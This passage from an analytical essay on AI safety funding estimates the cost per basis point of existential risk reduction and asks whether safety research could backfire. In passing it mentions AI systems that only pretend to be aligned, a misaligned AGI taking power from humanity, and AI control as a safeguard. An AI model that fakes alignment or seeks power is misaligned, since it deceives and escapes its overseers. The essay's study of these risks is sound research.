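The estimates so far were mostly one person's guesses, and a survey can replace them with the views of a group. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) compared AGI safety with resilient foods. These are foods, such as mushrooms, seaweed and protein grown from natural gas, that people could produce with little or no sunlight after a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption.

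ALLFED, an organisation that promotes resilient foods, sent a survey to 32 researchers who study global catastrophes. Eight replied, including two of the paper's authors, and four of the eight were affiliated with ALLFED. ALLFED asked them how much a full-scale nuclear war would reduce humanity's long-term potential, how much of that loss its work had already prevented, and how much more $100 million of research and planning would prevent. It then repeated the questions for a sudden 10% fall in world food production.

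None of the questions was about AGI. For the AGI side of the comparison, Denkenberger and colleagues adapted an unpublished model from the Oxford Prioritisation Project, which drew on work by two researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The model estimates how much the risk falls when the field doubles in size. Its average inputs are a 5% risk from AGI, a field of 500 researchers by the time AGI arrives, and a 3% cut in that risk if the field doubled. Each new researcher eventually adds 2.3 people to the field, counting themselves, and costs $6 million over a career. Multiplying these averages gives about 10 microdooms per new researcher, or $58 million per basis point. The full simulation gives a range equivalent to about $10 million to $5 billion per basis point.

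The paper ran the comparison with the survey's answers and again with inputs chosen by Anders Sandberg, one of the authors. The table shows how many times more cost-effective resilient foods were than AGI safety, and how confident each version was that they were better at all:

| Money for resilient foods | Survey inputs | Sandberg's inputs |
|---|---|---|
| The next dollar | 400 times (98%) | 100 times (99%) |
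| Average of the first $100 million | 20 times (92%) | 10 times (97%) |
| The hundred-millionth dollar | 6 times (84%) | 3–4 times (93%) |

The paper derives the figure of 400 from the experts' estimates of what $100 million would achieve in total, which give the average of 20. It assumes logarithmic returns, under which the value of a dollar is inversely proportional to the money already spent. Since people had spent less than $1 million on resilient foods, the next dollar came out about 20 times better than the average. For AGI safety, the comparison uses the value of a dollar at the $3 billion mark, which is what 500 researchers at $6 million each would cost. Most of the gap between the next dollar for food and the next dollar for AGI safety therefore comes from the assumption of logarithmic returns and the amounts spent.

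The two sets of inputs also show how far experts can differ. On average, survey respondents thought a nuclear war would destroy 42% of humanity's long-term potential, while Sandberg's estimate was 7%. For a 10% food shortfall, the figures were 13% and 0.03%, a more than 400-fold difference. Both versions favour resilient foods over AGI safety. The next dollar did more good in AGI safety only when three of the survey version's inputs, or five of Sandberg's, were set to their pessimistic ends. The AGI inputs, including the estimate of 0.1% to 10% for the effect of doubling the field, were not tested in this way.

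The authors acknowledge most of the survey's problems. People interested in resilient foods were more likely to reply, and the wording assumed that nuclear war does lasting damage and that preparation helps. The authors still preferred a small, biased survey to relying only on their own numbers, which is a fair choice for the food inputs.

The same team had already used an audience poll in *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021). People at a 2018 effective altruism conference listened to a presentation and then estimated how much of humanity's potential a worldwide loss of industry would destroy, with and without $30 million of preparation. They chose from four ranges, and the team recorded every answer in the highest range, 10% to 100%, as 30%.

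From the poll, the authors calculated that $30 million would prevent 40% of the loss on average, while Sandberg's estimate was 3%. They were 88% confident that the thirty-millionth dollar of preparation was more cost-effective than AGI safety using the poll's answers, but only about 50% confident using Sandberg's inputs. For the next dollar, their confidence was about 99% with either set of inputs, again partly because of logarithmic returns.

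The AGI estimate in that paper came from an earlier adaptation of the same Oxford model. Denkenberger and colleagues had removed one of its calculation methods and switched it from average to marginal researchers. These and other changes roughly doubled the estimated cost-effectiveness of AGI safety and made it considerably more uncertain. Asking a group of people about solar storms does not narrow that uncertainty. A proper elicitation for alignment would ask people with different views of the field what doubling the research would achieve, and neither paper did this.

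### Counting research output

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and field-building nonprofit, published models that measure research in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) instead of estimating risk. One QARY is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The work must be as relevant to safety as research on adversarial robustness, the ability of AI systems to withstand inputs designed to fool them.

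Other work counts for more or less than one QARY. The Center valued a professor's time at ten times a scientist's and a PhD student's at a tenth. It rated research on trojans, which are hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model, as ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. For each participant in a programme, the total over a 60-year career is

**QARYs = *s* × *a* × ∫₀⁶⁰ *h*(*t*) × *v*(*t*) × *p*(*t*) × *d*(*t*) × *k*(*t*) d*t***

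Here *s* is the value of the person's job relative to a scientist's, and *a* is ability. The other terms can change over time: *h* is the share of a full working year spent on research, *v* is the relevance of the topic, *p* is productivity relative to the person's peak, *d* is a discount for later work, and *k* is the chance that the person still works in AI. The benefit of a programme is the total with it minus the total without it.

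The Center's simplest example is a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, so *s* is 0.02. They start research in two years and continue until year 60, and every other term is 1. Each student therefore produces 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs. Without the programme they would have worked on topics with no relevance to safety, so *v* would be zero and they would have produced no QARYs. The programme therefore produces 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per $1 million.

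With more realistic inputs, the models gave these results:

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at a machine learning conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Talented scientist working on trojans for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
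| Atlas Fellowship for high-school students | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |

The scientist's 84 QARYs come from a single year of work. The Center assumed ten times the average ability and a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, then reduced the resulting 100 slightly to account for time and productivity. The social event scores 170 times as much per dollar because it costs about $15 per guest, many guests are professors, and the Center assumed that each guest would shift very slightly towards safety topics for years afterwards. That shift would be too small to detect, and if it is actually zero, the event has no benefit. Such events are hard to scale up, so the Center did not conclude that funders should pay only for them.

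The discount for later work matters too, especially for students. The Center assumed that research loses 20% of its value with each year of delay, because early researchers can shape a young field. At that rate, one year of research today is worth six years of research done eight years from now. Someone who thinks safety research becomes 20% more valuable each year, as researchers gain access to more advanced systems, would value a year of research today at less than a quarter of a year done eight years from now.

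Research output is easier to check than a guess about risk, because a programme can find out how many participants became researchers and what they work on. The Center gave this as a reason for using QARYs instead of basis points. But it also described most of its inputs as first-pass guesses, and QARYs exclude work by politicians, lobbyists or military leaders, whatever its effect on risk.

A funder who wants to compare the student group with anything outside research still has to put a value on a QARY. Suppose one is worth as much as an average year of work in the field that NunoSempere describes. In the middle case, 1,700 people working for 4.6 years make about 7,800 years. If that work removed 30 basis points of risk, the student group costs about $1.9 million per basis point. Across NunoSempere's range of 1 to 200 basis points, the cost runs from $56 million down to $0.3 million per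 basis point. If the average safety researcher works on topics ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, a QARY is worth a tenth as much, and each of those costs is ten times as high.

### What each method leaves to judgment

Every method combines some facts that a modeller can check with at least one that nobody can. If you put the uncheckable guesses in the same unit, the basis points of risk that a doubling of research would remove, you can compare them directly:

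| Method | What a modeller can check | What is left to judgment | Basis points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole field | Headcount, pay, length of careers | Risk removed so far | 3 (range 0.1–19) |
| Returns per doubling, one career | Field size, productivity of junior staff | Share of risk removed per doubling, size of the risk | 4, or 125 with the corrected risk |
| Cost to solve | Money spent so far | Cost of a solution, future spending | Up to 500 |
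| Expert survey | Who answered, and what they said | For AGI, the same as for returns per doubling | 16 |
| Research output | Participants, careers, topics | Weights for people and topics, value of a QARY | None |

The estimate for the whole field divides a risk reduction of 30 basis points among the 10.7 doublings since the first researcher. The cost-to-solve estimate of 500 assumes that superintelligent AI is certain to arrive and that failing to solve alignment means extinction, so a less pessimistic modeller would get a lower number from the same costs.

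If doubling all the alignment research done so far would cost $5 billion, an estimate that a doubling removes 3 basis points of risk implies a cost of about $1.7 billion per basis point. An estimate of 16 basis points implies about $310 million, and one of 125 implies $40 million. Much of the spread comes from disagreement about how large the risk is to begin with. A modeller who thinks the risk from AI is 25% will find alignment research 33 times as cost-effective as one who thinks it is 0.75%, even if they agree on what fraction of the risk the research removes.

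## What if the research makes things worse?

All of those estimates assume that more research reduces risk, and they differ only in how much. Some people who work on AI safety are less sure. In *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, Schmied (2026) puts the chance that the field has done more good than harm so far at "maybe 60%", with little confidence in that figure. Schmied quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who now works at the AI company Anthropic, as thinking that the odds of doing good are worse than 51 to 49. Karnofsky still calls AI safety a great cause to work in. Both views can be right, because a project that is barely more likely to help than to harm may still be worth funding if the harm would be small.

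### The break-even condition

A project lowers risk on average when the part of the general formula in square brackets is above zero:

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *m* > 0

Collecting the terms in *q* gives *q* × (1 + *m*) > *m*, so the condition is

**q > m ÷ (1 + m)**

| Harm as a multiple of help (*m*) | Chance of a good effect needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% |
| 0.3 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 | 50% |
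| 2 | 67% |
| 5 | 83% |

Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model sets harm at 0.3 times the size of help by default (*m* = 0.3), so a project helps on average even if three quarters of its effects are bad. If harm would be as large as help, Karnofsky's 51% chance of helping gives an expected risk reduction of only 2% of what a success would achieve, and Schmied's 60% gives 20%. If harm would be twice as large as help, a project with a 60% chance of helping would increase risk on average.

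The condition doesn't depend on the probability of effect or the size of success. If a project fails to meet it, a bigger budget can't make the project worthwhile and probably increases the expected harm.

### How research could raise risk

**More capable AI.** Safety research can make AI more useful, which brings in money and may lead to dangerous systems sooner. According to Schmied, people used to have this worry about training models on human feedback, and now have it about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and tests of what models can do. Michael Dickens, commenting on Hazem's career estimate, blamed much past safety research for making AI easier to commercialise. Dickens would have preferred more theoretical work, which companies can't turn directly into products.

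The same improvement can also reduce risk. As *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) points out, an AI agent that understands the world better is more capable, but also less likely to cause damage by accident. The paper recommends that researchers avoid capability gains where they can and report them alongside safety gains. *Safetywashing* (2024) offers a way to spot poor candidates for funding. If scores on a safety test rise closely with general capability, the property it measures will probably improve anyway as models get stronger. Research on that property then has little benefit to offset any harm from acceleration, so *m* is high.

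If alignment research speeds up AI development, risk could rise or fall. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a period in which AI advances until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Slower progress gives researchers more time to build up safety knowledge, which protects every later model, but it also prolongs the exposure to danger.

If the chance of catastrophe is 2% a month for 18 months, the total risk is about 30%. If slowing down doubles the period to 36 months and the extra safety knowledge halves the monthly risk to 1%, the total is still about 30%. Doubling the period therefore helps only if it cuts the average monthly risk by more than half. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) notes that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides, so nobody can show whether slowing down would cut the risk enough.

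*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives one reason to expect faster AI progress to do harm. AI systems can help with safety research, but if capabilities advance twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation before a more powerful one replaces it. Competition also pulls people and computing power away from safety.

In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky predicted that AI progress would slow only slightly if everyone worried about the risks stayed away from AI companies, because plenty of others want to win and would take the investment and much of the talent. He has a large financial stake in Anthropic through his marriage to one of its founders. His prediction is about people who build AI, but if their absence would make little difference, an outside research grant probably wouldn't speed up progress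 much either.

Research can make people less careful by making AI look safer than it is. *Representation Engineering* (2023) introduced a way to read and adjust a model's internal activity. In a form on the work's own risks, it warns that people may worry less about AI systems that only pretend to be aligned, and that developers or countries may race harder as a result. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a veteran writer on AI risk, made a similar point in a comment on Hazem's post, where he said that anyone who exaggerates their results feeds a demand for signs of progress.

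Research that really does make AI safer can have the same effect. *When is AI safety research harmful* argues that developers accept more risk than society should, because they would bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe, but that they still have a limit. Suppose a company will release a system only if it believes the risk of catastrophe is below 10%. The actual risk is 15%, and research cuts it to 8%. The research has raised the risk from zero to 8% if the company would otherwise have held the system back, but lowered it by 7 percentage points if the company would have released it anyway. So the research lowers risk on average only if the chance of release without it is above 53%. If Karnofsky is right that many developers don't believe in the risks, that chance may be well above 53%.

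Warnings about powerful AI can also persuade people to build it. NunoSempere points out that the rationality community, from which much of the AI safety field grew, was involved in creating DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these companies' success attracted less scrupulous imitators. Defenders of the field answer that anyone who blames it for these companies should also credit it for the wider effort to prevent AI catastrophes. Without that effort, they argue, the world might be facing the same technology less prepared.

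NunoSempere suggests that this harm may lie in the past, because everyone now knows that AI is powerful. That is a good reply for a funder considering a new grant, since a grant made today can't cause the founding of OpenAI. But it is a weaker defence of NunoSempere's benchmark, which averages over the field's whole history and so should include past harm.

**Uneven adoption.** *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, a 2026 post, argues that without regulation, only cautious companies adopt new safety measures, and they fall behind because the measures take time and computing power. Reckless companies then take the lead, attract more investment and use their better models to improve even faster. The post recommends moving money from research to lobbying if the budget can't cover both.

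The argument fails if safety measures are cheap, if customers prefer safer products, or if even the worst companies adopt some safety measures. The post concedes that its weakest premise may be that cautious companies are slower. Schmied left this route off the main list because Anthropic, a company that stresses safety, had taken the lead by June 2026. One company's lead doesn't prove that caution has no effect on speed, but it is hard to reconcile with a large slowdown.

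Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* (2024) that if AI is bound to fail eventually, and failures get worse as AI gets more powerful, then safety measures that postpone the first failure make it worse. They compare AI to a climber who is certain to fall. Giving her chalk helps her climb higher, so she falls further.

Cappelen and colleagues consider three replies:

- Safety may improve faster than danger grows. They doubt it, because safety depends on fallible people and devices and has to be nearly perfect, while causing damage takes no precision.
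- People may be able to limit the damage when a failure comes. They answer that the same obstacles apply, and that some harm, such as deaths, can't be undone.
- The first failure may be the wrong thing to look at. Suppose a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack larger, but fewer people die overall. They accept this, but reply that losing the village might lead people to protect the town.

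The disagreement therefore depends on whether a small AI disaster would frighten people into preventing a large one. Even a small effect would be enough, because at 830,000 expected deaths per basis point of extinction risk, a disaster that killed a million people would save lives on average if it lowered the risk by more than 1.2 basis points. But a disaster could also raise the risk, for example by pushing governments into a military race. The argument is also weaker against research that makes AI less likely ever to fail, because its premise is that failure is certain.

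Schmied lists several other ways the research could do harm. Activists can turn people against the cause, attempts to control AI systems could make them hostile, and the field could lose its integrity as it grows. Schmied also quotes Karnofsky's view that almost any work on AI, even alignment research, affects policy, because policymakers react to how solvable the problem looks. Policies can easily turn out badly, so the research's effect on policy could outweigh its direct effect.

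All these arguments help establish that harm is possible more than they help estimate its size, so they give a modeller reasons to lower *q* but almost no basis for setting *m*.

### Duffy's twelve projects

Duffy's report for Rethink Priorities varies the four inputs of the general formula across twelve hypothetical $100 million projects, rather than relying on one set of guesses. It gives the size of success per billion dollars, so the results are in basis points per billion too.

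| Scenario | *p* | *q* | *m* | *r* (bp per $1 billion) | Expected bp per $1 billion | Duffy's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.1–1.0 | 0.5–5 | 0.15 | Extremely plausible |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.1–1.0 | 1–10 | 0.3 | Extremely plausible |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.1–0.6 | 0.5–5 | 0.8 | Plausible |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.1–0.6 | 0.5–5 | 1.6 | Plausible |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.1–0.6 | 1–10 | 1.5 | Plausible |
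| 6 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.1–0.6 | 1–10 | 3.2 | Possible |
| 7 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.1–0.6 | 5–15 | 7.2 | Possible |
| 8 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.1–0.6 | 5–15 | 3.5 | Possible |
| 9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.1–1.0 | 50–150 | 6.9 | Possible |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.1–0.6 | 50–150 | 72 | Implausible |
| 11 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.1–0.6 | 500–1,000 | 567 | Implausible |
| 12 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.1–1.0 | 500–1,000 | 55 | Implausible |

The ratings come from a points system. A scenario gets one point each for a high *p*, a high *q* and a low *m*, and up to eight for a large *r*. The more points it has, the less plausible Duffy considers it.

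To check the results by hand, you need an average for each range. If each range covers the middle 90% of a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of high values, *r* averages about 2.02 bp in scenarios 1, 3 and 4. The average of *m* is about 0.40 for the wider range and 0.28 for the narrower one. The formula then gives:

| Scenario | *p* × *r* | *q* − (1 − *q*) × *m* | Expected bp per $1 billion | Cost per basis point |
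|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 × 2.02 | 0.55 − 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.37 | 0.15 | $6.7 billion |
| 3 | 0.9 × 2.02 | 0.55 − 0.45 × 0.28 = 0.42 | 0.8 | $1.3 billion |
| 4 | 0.9 × 2.02 | 0.90 − 0.10 × 0.28 = 0.87 | 1.6 | $630 million |

From scenario 1 to scenario 3, the result rises about fivefold. The higher *p* accounts for a factor of 4.5 and the smaller *m* for the rest. The chance that the project does harm also rises, from 9% to about 40%, but the expected value doesn't show this increase.

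From scenario 3 to scenario 4, *q* rises from 0.55 to 0.90 and the result doubles. Most of that gain comes from more frequent successes, because backfires do little harm in these scenarios. If a backfire did as much harm as a success does good, the same change in *q* would multiply the result by eight.

Scenarios 7 and 9 have almost the same expected value, and both have a 9% chance of doing harm. But a typical backfire adds about 37 bp per billion dollars in scenario 9 and less than 3 in scenario 7. Scenario 7 also succeeds 81% of the time, compared with 11% for scenario 9. A funder who dislikes the risk of doing harm would not consider them equal.

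None of the twelve projects could raise risk on average. Even at the lowest *q*, 0.55, harm would have to be more than 1.2 times as large as help, and Duffy limits it to a fraction of the help. Duffy lists this among the assumptions that favour existential risk work, along with the fairly high chance, even in the conservative scenarios, that $100 million has any effect. The grid shows that backfire can reduce the value of a good project by at most about a third in these scenarios. It can't help a funder recognise a bad project, and the points system doesn't either, because it penalises optimistic guesses without requiring a pessimistic one.

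### Models that leave out harm

NunoSempere admits that the AI safety community's overall effect may not be positive, but considers technical research "relatively harmless," so the benchmark includes only the good that the community has done. If there is a 60% chance that the effect was good, as Schmied guesses, and a bad effect would have been equally large, the median cost rises fivefold, from $27 million to about $135 million per basis point. If a bad effect would have been only 30% as large as a good one, the median cost roughly doubles, to $56 million.

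NunoSempere suggests that a funder who worries about harm could choose only projects that look safe, such as interpretability, or accept that some grants may do damage. Choosing safe projects is hard, since interpretability is also on Schmied's list of work that might speed up AI. In a discussion of *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, another modeller expected some people's work to do more harm than good, but added that everyone seems to disagree about whose.

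Dickens called the missing chance of harm the biggest gap in Hazem's career estimate. In reply, Hazem suggested a 90% chance that each doubling of staff cuts AI risk by 10%, and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%. On average, a doubling then removes

0.9 × 10% − 0.1 × 10% = 8%

of the risk, a fifth less than without the chance of harm. But Hazem's original model used 5% per doubling, so entering the new numbers as they stand would raise the estimate by 60%, from $5.1 million to about $8.2 million a year. To isolate the effect of possible harm, you have to keep the 5%. The average is then 4%, and the estimate falls to about $4.1 million a year. With a 60% chance of a good effect, it falls to about $1 million, and at 50% the career has no expected value at all.

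Dickens doubted that changing the inputs was the right response. In Dickens's view, nobody should start a career in AI safety without a theory of why past safety work did harm and a plan to avoid repeating it.

Funders who don't build models often leave out harm too. A common way to compare problems is to multiply their scale, neglectedness and solvability. All three numbers are positive, so the product can't be negative, even when the work does harm. *Assessment of AI safety agendas* proposes adding a fourth factor for uncertainty about whether the work helps or harms. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) advises funders to be more reluctant to support research that does harm as well as good, without suggesting how much more.

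### Harms that the formula misses

The formula assumes that a project that neither succeeds nor backfires leaves risk unchanged. Yudkowsky thinks this is rare, because even worthless research takes attention away from better work. If a project usually fails, even slight harm from each failure can cancel its expected benefit. In the cross-cause model, the alignment megaproject has a 97.3% chance of having no effect. Its expected benefit would disappear if each of those failures did 1.7% as much harm as a success does good. In Duffy's scenario 1, where the chance of no effect is 80%, each failure would have to do about 9% as much harm as a success does good.

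**Harm where more is at stake.** The formula also assumes that a basis point is worth the same whether a project adds it or removes it. That would be wrong if backfires coincided with fast expansion into space, a link that Rethink Priorities could not rule out. If the futures at risk from a backfire are worth *k* times as much as the futures that a success protects, the break-even condition becomes

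**q > m × k ÷ (1 + m × k)**

With *m* = 0.3 and *k* = 10, the chance of a good effect has to be above 75% instead of 23%. At the cross-cause model's default of 70%, a *k* of about 8 is enough to make the project harmful. There is no evidence that *k* is that high. But it could be above 1 if research that speeds up AI does most of its damage in worlds where technology is already advancing fast, since people in those worlds may also expand fastest.

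Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that alignment research can replace one catastrophe with another. Instead of a misaligned AGI that might take power from humanity, we could get an AGI that reliably does what its operators want and could help them take power. Deliberate misuse on that scale would be very hard without alignment, because nobody could steer the system.

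Many alignment techniques work for any goal. Developers train models on human feedback to make them helpful and harmless, but the same method could instil harmful goals if the developers chose to, a government coerced them, or someone stole the model. Even corrigibility, a system's willingness to accept correction, makes it easier for the wrong person to redirect the system. An AGI firmly committed to resisting misuse would probably succeed, but many people want an assistant that does what they ask.

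Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think some work avoids this trade-off. Research on robustness makes a model's behaviour more stable without giving anyone a new way to direct it. They also favour AI control, which means limiting what a model could do if it were misaligned. Above all, they favour good governance. Slowing the race between developers would reduce both kinds of catastrophe. They call their conclusion speculative and note that they examined only a few techniques.

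Suppose a technique removes 5 bp of takeover risk. It adds 2 bp of misuse risk if careful people control the most powerful AI, and 8 bp if reckless or malicious people do. Overall, the technique removes 3 bp of risk in the first case and adds 3 bp in the second. In the formula, *m* is 1 and *q* is the chance that careful people are in control. The quality of the research doesn't affect that chance, and every project that develops similar techniques depends on the same chance.

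Whether grants' outcomes are independent matters to a funder who hopes that good grants will outweigh bad ones. Suppose a funder makes 60 equal grants, each with a 60% chance of doing good and a 40% chance of doing equal harm. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that the harmful grants outnumber the good ones is about 4%. If every outcome depends on who controls the most powerful AI, the grants all do good or all do harm together, so the chance that the portfolio does harm is 40%. The expected value is the same in both cases.

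## What do funders think a basis point of risk reduction should cost?

Suppose a funder concludes, after allowing for backfire, that a project reduces risk at a cost of $300 million per basis point. The funder still has to decide whether that is a good price. Proposed figures range from about $5 million to more than $70 billion per basis point, mostly because the people proposing them were answering different questions.

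### Zhang's question

In November 2021, Linch Zhang of Rethink Priorities asked on the Effective Altruism Forum how much the effective altruism movement should be willing to pay to reduce existential risk by one basis point. Funders can use such a price to rule out whole causes. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid this century at about one in a million, which is a hundredth of a basis point. If a basis point is worth $100 million, eliminating the asteroid risk is worth $1 million, and a funder can reject any asteroid work that costs much more.

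Zhang's own threshold depended on the kind of grant. Zhang would fund a project with a solid estimate of $100 million per basis point, and probably an urgent one at $300 million. At $1 billion, Zhang leaned against full funding but would pay for research and early work, because more money might arrive later. Far above $10 billion, Zhang would not fund even research and early work, with a few exceptions.

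Zhang worked backwards to these figures from a project that people had gone from rejecting to accepting within a few years, without much new evidence. Zhang took the project's price as a sign of the funding bar, then adjusted for being more optimistic than other people about the project and about future donations. Zhang declined to name the project, so nobody else can check the starting point.

In 2022 Zhang proposed a fund based on the cost per basis point of risk reduction. It would give $30,000 to $10 million in early funding to projects that could each remove at least one basis point if everything went well, at a cost of $100 million to $1 billion per basis point. Asking for numbers rewards applicants who exaggerate, and Zhang accepted that the funded projects' claimed reductions might add up to ten times the total risk. Zhang argued that people exaggerate in words too, and that later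 funders could be stricter before a project grew large. The fund would mostly have avoided AI safety, because Zhang thought the target might be less useful in a field where it is less clear what needs doing. Six months later, Zhang had no real plans to launch it.

By September 2022 Zhang also worried that people would base large decisions on an off-the-cuff estimate and then cite each other, and suspected that the true price was higher. An unpublished set of estimates by Thomas Kwa had already taken its prices from Zhang's, according to NunoSempere. Later figures near $100 million to $1 billion may therefore not be independent support for Zhang's range.

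### The stated prices

Other people answered Zhang's question by starting from the value of lives. A forum user called Khorton arrived at $3.5 billion per basis point, and NunoSempere at more than $70 billion.

Open Philanthropy had already used a figure of $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion per basis point. The figure comes from Wiblin and Harris's January 2021 podcast *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, in which Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, discussed how to divide money between causes.

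More recently, Impact List, a website that ranks wealthy philanthropists by the good their donations do, priced work on AI risk in 2026 at $1.2 million per microdoom, or $120 million per basis point.

Dividing each price by the 830,000 expected deaths in a basis point of extinction risk gives a cost per life, counting only people alive today:

| Who | Date | Price per basis point | Cost per present life | Basis |
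|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | 2021 | $100 million–$1 billion | $120–$1,200 | Judgement about grants near the bar |
| Khorton | 2021 | $3.5 billion | $4,200 | Value of saving present lives |
| NunoSempere | 2021 | Over $70 billion | Over $84,000 | Value of saving present lives |
| Open Philanthropy | 2021 | $20 billion | $24,000 | Research on responses to new pathogens |
| Impact List | 2026 | $120 million | $145 | Research by language models |

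Khorton's price is close to what health charities would need to spend to save the same number of lives. NunoSempere's earlier answer is also based on the value of present lives, but implies that each life is worth about twenty times as much.

The Open Philanthropy figure Cotra described is for a programme to develop responses to new pathogens faster, not for alignment research. Open Philanthropy had studied the programme because it could absorb a great deal of money, and the team wanted to know whether they could still spend well if all their money went to protecting the long-term future. Cotra called the estimate conservative and thought that work on AI risk was more cost-effective. At $24,000 per present life saved, the programme is less cost-effective than the best health charities unless future generations count.

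Impact List estimates what existing work achieves, without separating average from marginal effects. According to *Introducing Impact List*, its figures come mostly from Anthropic and OpenAI's AI models, which draw heavily on earlier research by effective altruists, with some manual review. The figures may therefore repeat older guesses, so their closeness to the bottom of Zhang's range is weak evidence that either is right.

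### What a basis point is worth and what it costs

Much of the spread in the table arises because some figures are for what a risk reduction is worth and others are for what a funder should pay for it. The worth also depends on the benchmark used. NunoSempere suggests people might value a year of life at $50,000 to $100,000. At that value, and with forty years left per person, a basis point of risk reduction is worth $1.7 trillion to $3.3 trillion, compared with about $4.2 billion by the standard of health charities.

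What a funder should pay depends instead on the grants available and the size of the budget. Suppose a funder who wants to reduce existential risk has $1 billion and four proposals:

| Proposal | Cost | Risk removed | Price per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $200 million | 4 bp | $50 million |
| B | $300 million | 2 bp | $150 million |
| C | $500 million | 1 bp | $500 million |
| D | $1 billion | 0.5 bp | $2 billion |

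All four proposals cost less than $4.2 billion per basis point, so they are all more cost-effective than the health charities. But the funder can't afford them all. It could spend its whole budget on A, B and C and remove 7 basis points, or on D and remove only half a basis point. The right threshold is therefore $500 million per basis point, the price of the least cost-effective of A, B and C.

The most a funder should pay per basis point depends on its budget. With $500 million, the funder should stop after B, at $150 million per basis point. With $2 billion, it can afford all four, and the maximum rises to $2 billion per basis point. A funder with unlimited money would keep buying until the next basis point cost more than it was worth, and only in that case would the maximum price equal the value of a basis point.

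No existential risk funder is in that position. People discussing Zhang's question in 2021 thought the effective altruism movement might have $50 billion. That would have bought 2.5 basis points at Open Philanthropy's $20 billion per basis point. It would have bought 500 at Zhang's $100 million, though that price surely wouldn't have stayed constant.

### NunoSempere's three thresholds

NunoSempere turned the question of price into three thresholds, which a funder can use to sort proposals before studying them closely.

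One ambitious target is the price per basis point at which everyone trying to reduce existential risk could eliminate it by spending all their money. They should be eager to pay that price, because eliminating the risk would be a good outcome. NunoSempere put the money at $3 billion to $15 billion and the risk at 7% to 30%, or 700 to 3,000 basis points, over roughly the next century. Dividing the geometric midpoints of those ranges, $6.7 billion by 1,450 basis points, gives $4.6 million per basis point. The full simulation has a mean of $5.4 million and a range of $1.5 million to $13 million.

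The estimate for existing AI safety research, a median of about $27 million per basis point, is the benchmark that any new proposal has to beat. GiveWell uses cash transfers as a similar benchmark for health charities. NunoSempere had considered using the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to people and projects in the field, but its results vary too much from year to year and additional money achieves much less.

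NunoSempere estimated a ceiling by imagining the largest effort humanity could plausibly organise against a threat like misaligned AI. In this scenario, 10 million to 100 million people work for 5 to 50 years at $20,000 to $200,000 a year and lower the risk from 100% to zero. Values in the middle of these ranges (32 million people, 16 years and $63,000 a year) give a total of about $32 trillion. That is about $3 billion for each of the 10,000 basis points, with a range of $400 million to $23 billion.

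| Price per basis point | Decision |
|---|---|
| Below $5.4 million | Fund enthusiastically |
| Below $27 million | Fund |
| $27 million to $3 billion | Existing safety research is probably a better use of the money |
| Above $3 billion | Reject |

At $308 million per basis point, the worked example from the general formula is therefore less cost-effective than existing research. Duffy's most conservative project, at $6.7 billion, is above the ceiling. NunoSempere made a division error when deriving a price for Rethink Priorities' alignment megaproject. The mistaken price would meet even the ambitious target, but the corrected price misses the benchmark.

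The thresholds are less stable than they look in the table. The ambitious target rises in proportion to the money available, and the work was done several years before its publication in July 2026. With the $50 billion that people had in mind in 2021, the same division gives about $34 million. That is above the $27 million benchmark, so the ambitious target would be easier to meet than the ordinary one.

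The benchmark is an average cost. With logarithmic returns, the marginal cost is closer to $200 million per basis point, so a proposal at Zhang's $100 million is cheap enough by the marginal cost but too expensive by the average. NunoSempere also notes that the benchmark would need to be replaced if a new billionaire funded all the plausible research.

The ceiling assumes a starting risk of 100%. If the risk is only 14.5%, in the middle of the range used for the ambitious target, the same enormous project removes 1,450 basis points instead of 10,000, and each costs about $22 billion. Open Philanthropy's figure of $20 billion would then fall just under the ceiling. The ceiling is also based on what humanity as a whole could spend, and NunoSempere concedes that this doesn't strictly limit a small donor. The argument for using it anyway is that a project costing more per basis point couldn't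 solve the problem even if humanity spent all it could. That is a good reason to be suspicious of a large programme, but a weaker reason to reject a small project that was never meant to grow.

### Jones's model of what society should spend

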